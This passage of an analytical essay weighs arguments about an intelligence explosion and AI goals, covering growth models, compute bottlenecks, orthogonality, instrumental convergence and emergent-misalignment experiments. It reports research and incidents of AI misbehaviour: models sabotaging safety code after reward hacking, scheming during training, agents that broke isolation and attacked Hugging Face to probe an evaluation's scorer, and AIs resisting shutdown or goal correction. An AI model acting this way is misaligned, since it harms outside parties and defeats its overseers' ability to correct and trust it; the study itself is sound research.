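Ord generalised this contrast in August 2026. If each round adds a finite amount, a singularity requires infinitely many rounds within a finite time, so the generation times must shrink towards zero fast enough to add up to a finite total. Ord proved that capability reaches a singularity exactly when that total is finite and the gains add up to infinity.

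Suppose the first round takes a year, the next half a year, the next a quarter, and so on. The total never exceeds two years, so infinitely many rounds fit into that time. Suppose instead that the rounds take a year, half a year, a third, a quarter, a fifth, and so on. These times also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if every round multiplies capability by an enormous number. If the rounds shrink only slightly faster than this, even tiny, diminishing gains can produce a singularity.

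The American computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described self-improvement that accelerates in 1985. If computers did the research needed to double their own speed, and the first doubling took two years, the next would take one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Their speed would become infinite after four years. But building a chip factory and training a large model both take time, however fast the engineers think.

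Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds of self-improvement can become arbitrarily short. The slower loops, which involve training and chips, all seem to need some minimum time, and he expects the quick ones, such as an agent rewriting its own scaffold, to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes. If rounds have a minimum length and each one raises capability by a fixed percentage, growth eventually becomes exponential. Ord describes a plausible course in which progress starts at a human pace, accelerates as automation shortens the rounds, continues exponentially at machine speed, and levels off near some limit.

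Princeton CITP's posts argued that the growth rate can't become infinite, and treated faster-than-exponential growth as ruled out too. That inference holds in the ordinary growth equation, where any *r* above 1 leads to a singularity. But when each round of self-improvement takes time, growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching a singularity. Ord considers this the normal result of strongly increasing returns.

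Growth without a singularity may still be dangerous, because the danger depends on how much changes before people can respond. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period sets a minimum length for each round of self-improvement, which rules out a mathematical singularity. But if the rest of each round took no time, 26 rounds would still fit into a year, and at a gain of 35% per round, capability would rise about 2,400-fold. These assumptions are extreme, but they show that a short minimum doesn't guarantee a manageable pace.

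Faster progress could be hard to manage even if the curve keeps its shape. Ord considers a case in which AI simply speeds up progress tenfold. People would then have a year to deal with what would otherwise be a decade of new systems, and safety research, deliberation inside companies and government regulation might not speed up to match. Each release could also be a bigger jump from the last, which would give society less chance to learn from the failures of moderately capable systems. A developer a few months ahead could gain a very large lead.

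Measurements may not give clear warning either. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after never reaches a singularity if the pattern continues, though it can look like the approach to one. Ord's conditions concern the whole future course of the process, so no stretch of data can confirm or rule out a singularity without assumptions about what comes later. Whether growth appears to reach a singularity also depends on the scale used. METR's time horizon measures how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It could go to infinity simply because a model had stopped making mistakes on that kind of task.

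### Whether thinking can replace experiments

The derivation of *r* assumed that extra AI researchers remain useful when the computing power for experiments stays fixed. Sceptics argue that if every promising idea needs a large test run, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for computing time. But better thinking might let a laboratory choose its experiments more carefully or learn as much from smaller ones.

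Economists express the disagreement in terms of the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Suppose a laboratory gets a hundred times as many researchers but no more computing power, and the two inputs have equal weight. If σ is 2, its research effort rises about thirtyfold. If σ is 0.5, its research effort not quite doubles, and adding more researchers would never take it past double.

This changes the exponent *r*, which remains 1 + λ − β in the long run only if σ is above 1. When σ is below 1, additional researchers eventually contribute almost nothing, so λ drops out and *r* falls back to 1 − β. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as technology advances, in which case human researchers could have started one without AI. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider that condition fairly implausible, so they think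 whether software alone could drive an explosion depends heavily on σ.

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from four companies: OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. Computing power became far cheaper relative to wages over this period. A company that can easily replace staff with computing power should respond by using much more of it per employee, while one that can't should hardly change the ratio. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

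The baseline version compares staff with the raw computing power used for research and gives σ = 2.58, which means that the two replace each other easily. The alternative version instead counts how many experiments near the size of the company's largest models that computing power would allow. Each such experiment gets more expensive as the models grow, even though computing power is getting cheaper. This version gives σ = −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that more thinking achieves nothing without more large experiments.

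Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two. One result counts against the baseline. If the baseline were correct, accounting for the size of frontier training runs should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed enormously. Calculating the price of computing power differently also lowers the baseline estimate from above the critical value of 1 to 0.89.

The alternative has its own problem, because nobody outside the companies knew how much computing power went into research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one third of the amount used for training, based on a 2024 news report about OpenAI. They acknowledge that this practically fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance. Epoch AI later estimated that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went into experiments and only 10% into final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would matter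 little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but there is no good reason to think it did.

The study shows that the argument depends on whether small experiments can reliably predict what happens at full size, but it doesn't resolve that question. Whitfill and Wu treat researchers' skill at making these predictions as fixed. AI systems that got better at this would loosen the bottleneck, but Whitfill and Wu can't tell from their data whether that is happening, because they assumed that AI did none of the research before 2025.

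Other evidence suggests that large experiments do matter. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) discusses a finding by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that past improvements in algorithms have helped large models much more than small ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms would bring little benefit until a company had the computing power to exploit them. But researchers expected computing power to keep growing, so they had little reason to look for methods that work well at small scale, which may explain the finding.

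### Whether the present loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to determine whether the loop is already self-sustaining. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress would continue to speed up with staff, computing power and other outside inputs held fixed. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capability that becomes infinite in finite time, a narrower meaning than the one used here. In their simplest calibrated model, acceleration is self-sustaining if the product of three quantities exceeds 1.

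The return to research, which is λ divided by β in Jones's terms, can be estimated by comparing how fast algorithms improve with how fast research inputs grow. Cunningham and colleagues use a figure of about threefold a year for both, so the return is about 1. They also estimate how capability changes as algorithms improve. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Anthropic modelled its own index, and find that making training about 2.7 times as efficient adds roughly 6.5 points.

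The remaining factor is how much one more point on the index adds to research effort. It must add more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, for the product to exceed 1. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, for example, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, brought no clear productivity gain, and Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers reported in the spring of 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points works out to about 9% per point. The product is then just under 0.6, so each gain leads, through better AI assistance, to a further gain a little over half its size. These further gains speed up progress, but they get smaller each time and eventually fade out.

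The difference between 9% and 15% deserves little weight. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and research also needs experiments that a faster engineer doesn't speed up. Both points suggest the true return is below 9%. But 9% is an average since early 2025, and the recent return may well be higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. METR later found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, but it didn't hold the company's inputs fixed, so the finding doesn't settle how large the return is.

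The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year rather than threefold. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the return to research roughly doubles and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. Their conclusion that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining is a reasonable best guess, but changing this one input would reverse it.

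Even a self-sustaining acceleration could be brief. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process became free, training would still cost half as much as before, and further savings would have to come from the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call these brief accelerations growth spurts. They also consider a narrow acceleration, in which AI improves quickly at optimising algorithms and other tasks with checkable answers, but much more slowly at everything else. That would fit the contrast between Anthropic's supervision experiment and the agents' rejected research papers.

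Money could strengthen the loop. More capable systems earn more revenue, which pays for more computing power and data, so a company might overcome a bottleneck that would stop a purely software-driven process. This route is slower because it involves building data centres, and it also depends on public consent. At least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition.

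*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar condition by a different method, using an idea from epidemiology, where an outbreak grows if each case causes more than one new case. Its reproduction number compares the research productivity that a gain in capability adds with the productivity lost because the remaining problems are harder. When this number is above 1, gains grow from one development cycle to the next, and when it is below 1, they fade.

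A well-funded, well-staffed laboratory can therefore make rapid progress with a reproduction number below 1. Another may have passed 1 without any visible sign, because amplification is weak near the threshold. Cycle length also limits speed. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, a small gain can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year, however many researchers the laboratory adds. As the remaining problems get harder, the number can fall below 1 again, until a new approach opens up easier problems. If improvements at one laboratory raise productivity at the others, Burtsev's model also allows an industry to pass the threshold when none of its laboratories has done so alone.

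### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, a French AI researcher then at Google, rejected the idea in a 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. According to a summary quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet denied that general intelligence exists. He argued that a brain is one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. In his view, the environment currently limits human intelligence more than the brain does, and most of that intelligence is stored outside individual brains, in civilisation. A machine that improved only its own "brain" would therefore soon be held back by something else. Mind Matters (2018) reports that Chollet expected intelligence to keep advancing linearly, as he believed science does.

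Yudkowsky replied that December in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had complained that believers treat intelligence as a kind of superpower. Yudkowsky said this describes a human well from a chimpanzee's perspective, and that the civilisation of 2017 might in a sense seem magical to people in 1517. He also pointed out that recursive self-improvement is only one factor in how fast capability can grow. Go-playing programs had just improved very quickly without anything he would call seed AI.

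The comparison with chimpanzees rebuts part of Chollet's argument. A chimpanzee brought up in a human home has access to human culture but doesn't learn algebra, so the brain matters as well as its surroundings. The comparison with 1517 is weaker and arguably supports his argument, because human brains have hardly changed since then while accumulated knowledge has grown enormously.

Language models have also weakened part of Chollet's objection since 2017. They learn from a large share of what people have written and can use much of the software people use, so they aren't isolated from human culture. The strongest part of his objection is that something outside the mind can limit progress. In AI research, the most likely limit is computing power for experiments, but whether it limits progress depends on the value of σ, which is unresolved.

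### Thorstad's objection and the returns on intelligence

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad makes a more economic case against the idea that self-improving systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He notes that its defenders include Good and the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, and that a sizeable minority of AI researchers accept it. But he argues that it requires a kind of sustained, accelerating growth that nobody should expect without very strong evidence.

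Thorstad gives several reasons to doubt that self-improvement would keep accelerating. Ideas get harder to find. By the 2010s, for example, doubling the number of components on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. A process with many necessary parts tends to run at the pace of its slowest part. Hardware eventually meets physical limits. And exponential increases in computing power have often produced only linear gains in performance, as in computer chess.

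The chip example is good evidence that β is well above zero, but a high β doesn't rule out acceleration. The chip industry had to recruit and train its additional researchers, whereas a loop of AI systems would produce its own. Acceleration depends on whether λ exceeds β, and the history of chips provides little evidence about how well copies of an AI system would work together. The slowest-part argument again concerns computing power and experiments. Physical limits must eventually end growth, but a process could far exceed human ability before reaching them.

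Ord's paper weakens the argument from chess. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise in rating means the odds of beating a given opponent are growing exponentially. Whether progress looks linear or exponential therefore depends on the scale, and there is no agreed scale for intelligence as a whole. For the same reason, an exponential curve is not proof of an explosion.

Yudkowsky presented the case for strong returns in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He defined the central issue as the return on cognitive reinvestment, or how much extra thinking a system gains by using its thinking to improve itself. One of his main pieces of evidence was human evolution. Over several million years, natural selection kept favouring larger and more capable brains in our ancestors, with no obvious sign that each increase was worth much less than the one before. The step from an ape's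 brain to a human one was fairly small in biological terms, but it made science and cities possible.

Evolution provides some evidence about the value of a better brain, but much less about how hard one is to design, because our ancestors didn't design theirs. In the growth equation, this is some evidence about the effect of raising *A* and very little about β. Yudkowsky treated the overall return as an open problem and urged people on both sides to write down growth curves that historical evidence could contradict.

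Thorstad's scepticism is best understood as a warning against assuming that *r* is above 1. It would be a weaker objection to the more modest premise that AI research will run several times faster for a few years and then slow down. That premise could still support a halt if those few years were enough to produce systems that people couldn't control.

### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies and four had done so before. Nine came from universities, three from other parts of industry and two from nonprofits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI might speed up AI research, whether the participants expected an intelligence explosion, what would change their minds, how companies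 would deploy such systems, and what the risks were.

Participants most often expected gradual change. Seventeen described models that first become very good at programming and then take over more and more of AI research. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could recursively improve themselves. Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, mainly because it would speed up every other risk and leave institutions too little time to adapt.

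Participants agreed much less about explosive growth. In 16 interviews, they gave technical reasons for doubting it. They cited computing power as a limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished between carrying out research and deciding what to research, and they often expected the second to be harder for AI. Two of them thought producing ideas would be less difficult than telling good ones from bad, a problem much like the shortage that Anthropic now reports.

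The main division was between companies and universities. Most of the researchers at frontier companies saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The company researchers had watched earlier objections fail and discussed the subject regularly at work. Some academics said that raising it could damage a colleague's reputation. Company researchers have better information because they are closer to the work, but people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies, and the need to impress investors gives them a stronger incentive to be optimistic.

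Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about 86% did not take part. They recruited some participants because they had published on the subject and others through personal contacts, so the numbers can't represent AI researchers in general. One of their definitions also described an intelligence explosion as exponential growth, a lower standard than some of the sceptics had in mind. The interviews took place before the systems of 2026 existed.

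In a METR pilot study from the same summer, participants estimated the chance that effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among people with strong forecasting records. METR's later finding at Anthropic makes 8% look low, though it is based on a different measure and covers only one company.

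## Why more intelligence would not bring friendly goals

Premise 3 is that greater intelligence would not make an AI system care about people. If it did, a self-improvement loop that carried AI far past human ability would be welcome. Defenders of the premise argue that intelligence can serve almost any goal, that most goals give a system reasons to protect itself and gather resources, and that human values are too complex for a designer to get right by accident.

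### Intelligence and final goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) called the first of these claims the orthogonality thesis. He argued that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, which is something an agent wants for its own sake. Intelligence and final goals would then be orthogonal, like two axes of a graph at right angles, where a point's position along one doesn't determine its position along the other.

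He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A chess program has this skill on a small scale. If its programmer reversed the sign of the score, the program would search for losing moves as expertly as it had searched for winning ones.

Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might have no room for a complicated goal, and a system with a strong goal of being stupid might not stay intelligent for long. His view is compatible with the existence of moral truths. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may well be irrational, but he can still plan brilliantly. Similarly, a machine could lack whatever it takes to respond to moral truths and still plan better than anyone else.

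In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the Eindhoven philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon contend that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. They think an AI could escape human control only if it had general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask what matters. But they think the orthogonality thesis is true only of instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching a goal that somebody else has set. They imagine a vastly improved Go program. If it can work out that it can't win while switched off, or that killing everyone would improve its chances, they ask why it couldn't also work out that some things are more important than winning at Go, just as people reflect on their goals and sometimes change them.

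The program could have that thought. Predicting people well requires a good deal of knowledge about ethics, and language models already discuss the subject fluently. But people who give up a goal after reflection usually do so because it conflicts with something else they care about. A machine whose only goal was winning at Go would have no other goal for it to conflict with, and would judge any proposed new goal by whether adopting it led to more wins.

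Müller and Cannon consider the reply that a machine might have moral insight without moral motivation, and object that it needs its own defence. They are right that this claim doesn't follow from the definition of intelligence, and philosophers have disagreed about it since Hume and Kant. Premise 3 requires only that insight doesn't reliably bring motivation, which is easy to believe, since plenty of people know they are hurting others and carry on. Müller and Cannon also accept that a highly capable AI with purely instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage.

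### How a harmless goal could kill people

The American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave an early account of why an AI with harmless goals might still cause harm. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), he argued that almost all advanced systems would try to improve themselves, protect their goals from alteration, avoid damage and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless the designers explicitly counteract them.

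Bostrom thought the word "drive" was misleading, because most people have good reason to fill in a tax return but nobody has a drive to do it. He preferred the term "instrumental convergence". Some intermediate aims, such as staying in existence, make an agent more likely to achieve its final goals, for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that people value many different things and that losing even one of them could ruin the future. A superintelligence that shared every human value except the dislike of boredom might find the single best experience and fill the future with repetitions of it.

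Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi. Becoming more intelligent makes this AI better at calculating but gives it no reason to want anything else. Like the AI in Minsky's story about the Riemann hypothesis, it would gain from turning the resources people need into computers. It would also have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because then it couldn't calculate. If it were powerful enough, it would calculate more digits with people gone, so it could kill everybody even if it didn't hate anyone.

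The programmers might try to prevent this by adding a rule against killing. The AI could then keep everyone alive but unconscious, which would take very little electricity. They could add rules about consciousness and freedom, but each rule covers only what they have thought of. The intricacy of human values matters because a strong optimiser will sacrifice whatever the rules leave out if doing so yields more digits.

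A modest goal doesn't necessarily help. Bostrom pointed out that an AI told to make 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32. It would do this only if the extra checking didn't mean giving up anything it cared about. His argument is also clearest for a single superintelligence without serious rivals. He acknowledged that competition could change what such a system had reason to do, in ways nobody yet fully understood.

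### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

All this establishes only that a lethal AI is possible. Bostrom himself warned in a footnote that orthogonality concerns which combinations of goal and intelligence are logically possible, not how easy any of them would be to build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes writers on AI risk for defending this modest claim and then relying on a much stronger one, that hostile goals are likely.

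Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had held the title of director of research at the Singularity Institute, made a similar complaint in a 2010 blog post, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies republished. He used the name "Scary Idea" for the view that anyone who builds advanced AI without a provably safe design, or something close to it, will very probably end the human race. He said he had never seen a clear argument for this view, so he put one together himself. Its premises were that a mind picked at random would probably not be friendly, that human values are fragile, and that a hard takeoff is fairly likely and would end badly unless the AI started from a provably friendly design.

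Goertzel found the first ingredient reasonably plausible, though he wondered whether broad intelligence might bring some sense of connection with other beings. He rejected the rest, or at least saw no good argument for them. He thought human values were fairly robust because they have changed a great deal over history and take many forms. He considered a hard takeoff possible, but very unlikely before some AI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human. He wrote that showing that something frightening is possible is very different from showing that it is likely.

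That is a good answer to anyone who claims near certainty, but a weaker one to the case for a halt, which can rest on a moderate probability if the loss is large enough. His point about robust values is also less reassuring than it looks. The changes he had in mind took place among people, who have similar bodies and brains and need the same things to live. Their history is poor evidence about how people would fare under a powerful system that shared all but one of their values.

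Goertzel was more convincing about how a machine might acquire values. He expected it to learn them by interacting with people, without anyone first defining them mathematically. Companies now do something similar when they train language models on human writing and on people's judgements of the models' answers. If a system can learn human values from examples, nobody has to write them all down, so the point about their intricacy is much weaker. However, a system could still learn what people value and not act on it.

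### Gallow's test of instrumental convergence

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examines whether instrumental convergence is strong enough to make catastrophe the likely outcome. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are chosen at random from all possible desires. Each complete way the world could go (a "world", for short) has a number that measures how much Sia wants it. The numbers are independent of one another and have the same expected value, and each is as likely to fall a given amount above that value as below it.

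Sia is then just as likely to prefer one act as the other in any choice between two, such as seizing a power station or taking up gardening. Biases appear only in more complicated choices, where Gallow finds three.

Sia leans towards acts with predictable results. She values an uncertain act at the average of the worlds it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities, and averages tend to fall near the middle. If the numbers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*, the standard deviation of her valuation of an act is

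*s* × √(*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …)

where the *p*s are the probabilities of the worlds. For an act with a certain outcome this is simply *s*. For an act that could lead with equal probability to any of four worlds, it is half of *s*. The more predictable act is therefore more likely to come out best of all the options, and also more likely to come out worst.

She also tends to keep her options open. Suppose a game offers five different prizes, one a day, and ends when she takes one. She takes the first only if she prefers it to each of the other four, so if the values she places on the five prizes have the same distribution, she waits 80% of the time.

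Finally, she tends to preserve her desires. Suppose she can either keep her present desires and choose between two prizes later, or change her desires in a way that commits her to the first prize. If she keeps them, she gets whichever of two worlds she prefers, and if she changes them, she gets a third world, whatever it is worth to her. If the values of the three worlds are drawn from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times out of three. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires even this tendency. Whether a system's goals would survive its own redesign is a further question.

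Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or technology. A preference for more choices can even work against survival. Sia, his hypothetical superintelligent agent, may choose to play Russian roulette, if she gets another choice each time she survives, over a safe option that ends the game. He concludes that instrumental rationality gives at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe.

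Gallow's result depends heavily on the assumption that Sia's desires for different worlds are unrelated. She might love one world and loathe another that differs from it by a blade of grass. An agent that wants digits of pi, by contrast, ranks worlds by the number of digits and ignores almost everything else, so more computers nearly always help. Gallow has shown that rationality alone doesn't make an agent seek resources, and that whether it does also depends on what sort of goals it has. Companies mostly give their systems goals with a consistent theme, such as raising a score or finishing a project, but many of these goals are small and urgent. In Gallow's example, an agent that wants to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible wouldn't take over the world first, because that would delay it.

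Gallow also separates two ideas that Bostrom treated as one: that a resource would help an agent achieve its goals, and that the agent would try to acquire it. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their goals, but few people try to become billionaires, because they would have to give up too much and would usually fail. Thorstad makes the same distinction in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. A common reply is that a superintelligence would have to give up much less to acquire resources. This is plausible for money and materials, but the agent might also have to give up other things it would rather keep, and what those are depends on its goals.

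Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that an AI could want power without wanting it enough to exterminate people. States seek power, yet they don't usually destroy every competitor, and one reason may be that they care at least a little about foreigners. A little concern might also be enough to stop a superintelligence from exterminating people, if sparing them required it to give up almost nothing. But states also hold back for fear of retaliation, which a system without rivals would not have to consider.

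### Counting possible goals

Some writers argue that unfriendly goals are likely, not just possible, because only a tiny share of all possible goals are compatible with human survival. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, criticise a version of this argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. His version is about scheming, where an AI behaves well during training in order to gain power later. A great many goals would give an AI a reason to scheme, whereas sincere good behaviour requires fairly specific ones, so on a simple count there are more possible schemers.

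Belrose and Pope show that the same reasoning gives a false result elsewhere. Researchers trained a neural network to add four-digit numbers, using 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Almost every function that gives the right answers to those 992 gives wrong answers to nearly all the rest. Counting functions would therefore lead us to expect the network to fail on new problems, but such networks do learn to add. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced networks that do fail on new examples, scoring almost perfectly on their training examples and no better than chance on others. Ordinary training avoids such networks, so it doesn't pick at random from everything that fits the data.

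Belrose and Pope argue that the underlying mistake is to give every possibility the same probability when nothing is known about them. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a forum post, uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the problem. The puzzle is how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle. The answer is one third if you choose the chord's two ends at random, one half if you choose a point along a radius, and one quarter if you choose the chord's midpoint. The probability is undefined until the method of choosing is specified, and the method that produces an AI's goals is training.

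These objections defeat the simple count, but they don't establish that training will produce the goals people want. Memorisation was much easier to detect in the addition experiment than scheming would be, because a network that had only memorised its examples would fail on new sums. A scheming AI would do well on new tests, at least while it believed that they were tests. Good test results therefore can't distinguish between two motives that lead to the same behaviour.

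Belrose and Pope reply that an AI has no hidden motive of this kind. In their view, a goal is just a convenient way to describe a pattern in behaviour, and if training gets the behaviour right in every situation the system is likely to meet, there is nothing more to worry about. But they concede that nobody knows which learned patterns will become stronger in unfamiliar situations, and a system far more capable than its overseers would probably meet many of them.

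In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end anyway. The agent competently pursued the wrong goal, but it had learned something close to the intended one, which would be unlikely if goals were selected at random.

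### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Experiments on language models can test more directly what sort of goals training produces. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

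The researchers classed about 20% of the modified GPT-4o's answers as misaligned on a set of questions chosen to bring out the effect. Some of these answers said that AI should enslave humanity, and others gave dangerous advice. The rate was about 6% on questions fixed in advance, and the original GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to either set. In an expanded version of the paper, published in *Nature* in January 2026, the rate reached 50% in some cases.

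Anthropic found a similar effect in more realistic training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users and reason about harmful goals. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. Standard safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

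Both experiments also give some reason for optimism. Betley and colleagues trained another model on the same insecure code, but in these examples the user explained that the code was for a computer security class. This model showed no broad misalignment. MacDiarmid and colleagues told a model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. In both cases, the wider misbehaviour seems to have come more from the model's picture of what kind of assistant it was than from the code or the cheating itself. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour in a model misaligned in this way.

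In a 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that present training methods will produce AIs with preferences utterly unlike human ones. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical review, objects that they offer an analogy with evolution in place of evidence. The experiments don't fully support either side. The misbehaving models sound like human villains, as one might expect of systems that learned from human writing, rather than like minds picked at random from a vast range of possible minds. But a small flaw in training can affect much of a model's behavior, and a model can behave well in conversation while misbehaving elsewhere. The experiments also provide little evidence about final goals, since a model that gives a monstrous answer to one question in five doesn't appear to be pursuing any single aim.

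### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest known case outside an experiment was an attack from 11 to 13 July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried it out during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI paused part of its training and then published the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* in August. METR released an independent investigation at the same time.

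According to METR, the evaluation involved about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. They found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

This looks like instrumental convergence on a small scale. The agents went beyond the limits of the test to get information about the scorer that would help them with their task. Nobody had to give them a hostile or even a strange goal. The agents were competent enough to break into a real company, but that competence didn't make them respect the boundaries their developers had intended.

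The incident is much weaker evidence that the agents had a settled aim against humanity. An agent with such an aim should pursue it across different tasks, including ones where it has no score to improve, but METR's explanation ties the attack to the scoring of one evaluation. Around 500 of the agents didn't take part, and the other 700 may not have reached the same decision independently, since they could read one another's messages. METR inferred the agents' purpose from what they did and wrote, so its explanation could be incomplete, but assuming they wished to harm people goes far beyond what the facts require.

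## Whether goals survive repeated self-modification

An AI system that rebuilds itself many times may not keep its original goals. Under Premise 4, the goals a system has at takeoff either persist or drift without becoming friendly. If goals persist, developers need to get them right only once, but if goals drift, a system that starts out friendly might not stay friendly.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

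The main argument for persistence comes from Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture on his basic AI drives. A system that makes its own software more efficient benefits for the rest of its existence. But if the change also alters its goals, it will do badly for the rest of its existence, judged by the goals it has when it makes the decision. Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books and somehow acquires the goal of burning them. A capable system would therefore study itself carefully before changing anything, and would write out its goals explicitly so that later versions didn't misread them. (To say that a system "wants" something means here only that it acts as if it did.)

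The argument holds only if the agent can foresee how a change to itself would affect its later behaviour, and evaluates that behaviour by its present goals. Without that foresight, it might lose its goals by accident. If it instead evaluated the future by whatever goals it would have then, it could give itself a goal that is easy to achieve.

Omohundro described some exceptions, all of which he considered rare. A system might delete part of a very long description of its goals to save storage. It might add a desire for revenge and show it to its rivals to deter attacks. His *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that a defeated military system would accept new goals that kept some of the old ones if the alternative was destruction.

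The same tendency protects good goals and bad ones. In the 2013 paper, a chess robot resists programmers who try to make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. A friendly AI would likewise protect its friendliness against vandals and its own mistakes. An AI whose goals were slightly wrong would protect the error, even after its makers had noticed it.

But an agent that reasons this way would risk losing its goals if the expected gain, judged by those goals, were large enough. Suppose each rewrite lets the chess robot play 50% more games, but carries a 10% risk that the new version won't care about chess at all. The expected number of games rises by 35%, so the robot accepts. After ten such rewrites, the expected number has risen about twentyfold, but there is a 65% chance that the robot no longer cares about chess.

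Omohundro also expected self-improving systems to remove inconsistencies from their preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, and a system with such a loop would have reason to fix it. But dropping any one of the three preferences would fix it, and the system's goals don't determine which to drop. Current language models may well have many conflicting tendencies. The model in Anthropic's cheating experiment, for example, behaved well in conversation and badly when working as an agent. If such a model made its preferences consistent, it might change its goals.

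### The proof requirement and Löb's theorem

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine turns Omohundro's caution into a strict rule by requiring a proof before it rewrites itself. While one part of the machine works on its task, another looks for a proof that making a particular rewrite now would serve the machine's goal better than continuing to search. A change that spoiled the goal couldn't pass, because the machine judges every change, including a change to the goal itself, by its current goal. However, Zhang and colleagues prove that no procedure can tell, for every possible change, whether it is an improvement, so a machine that requires proof will miss some good changes.

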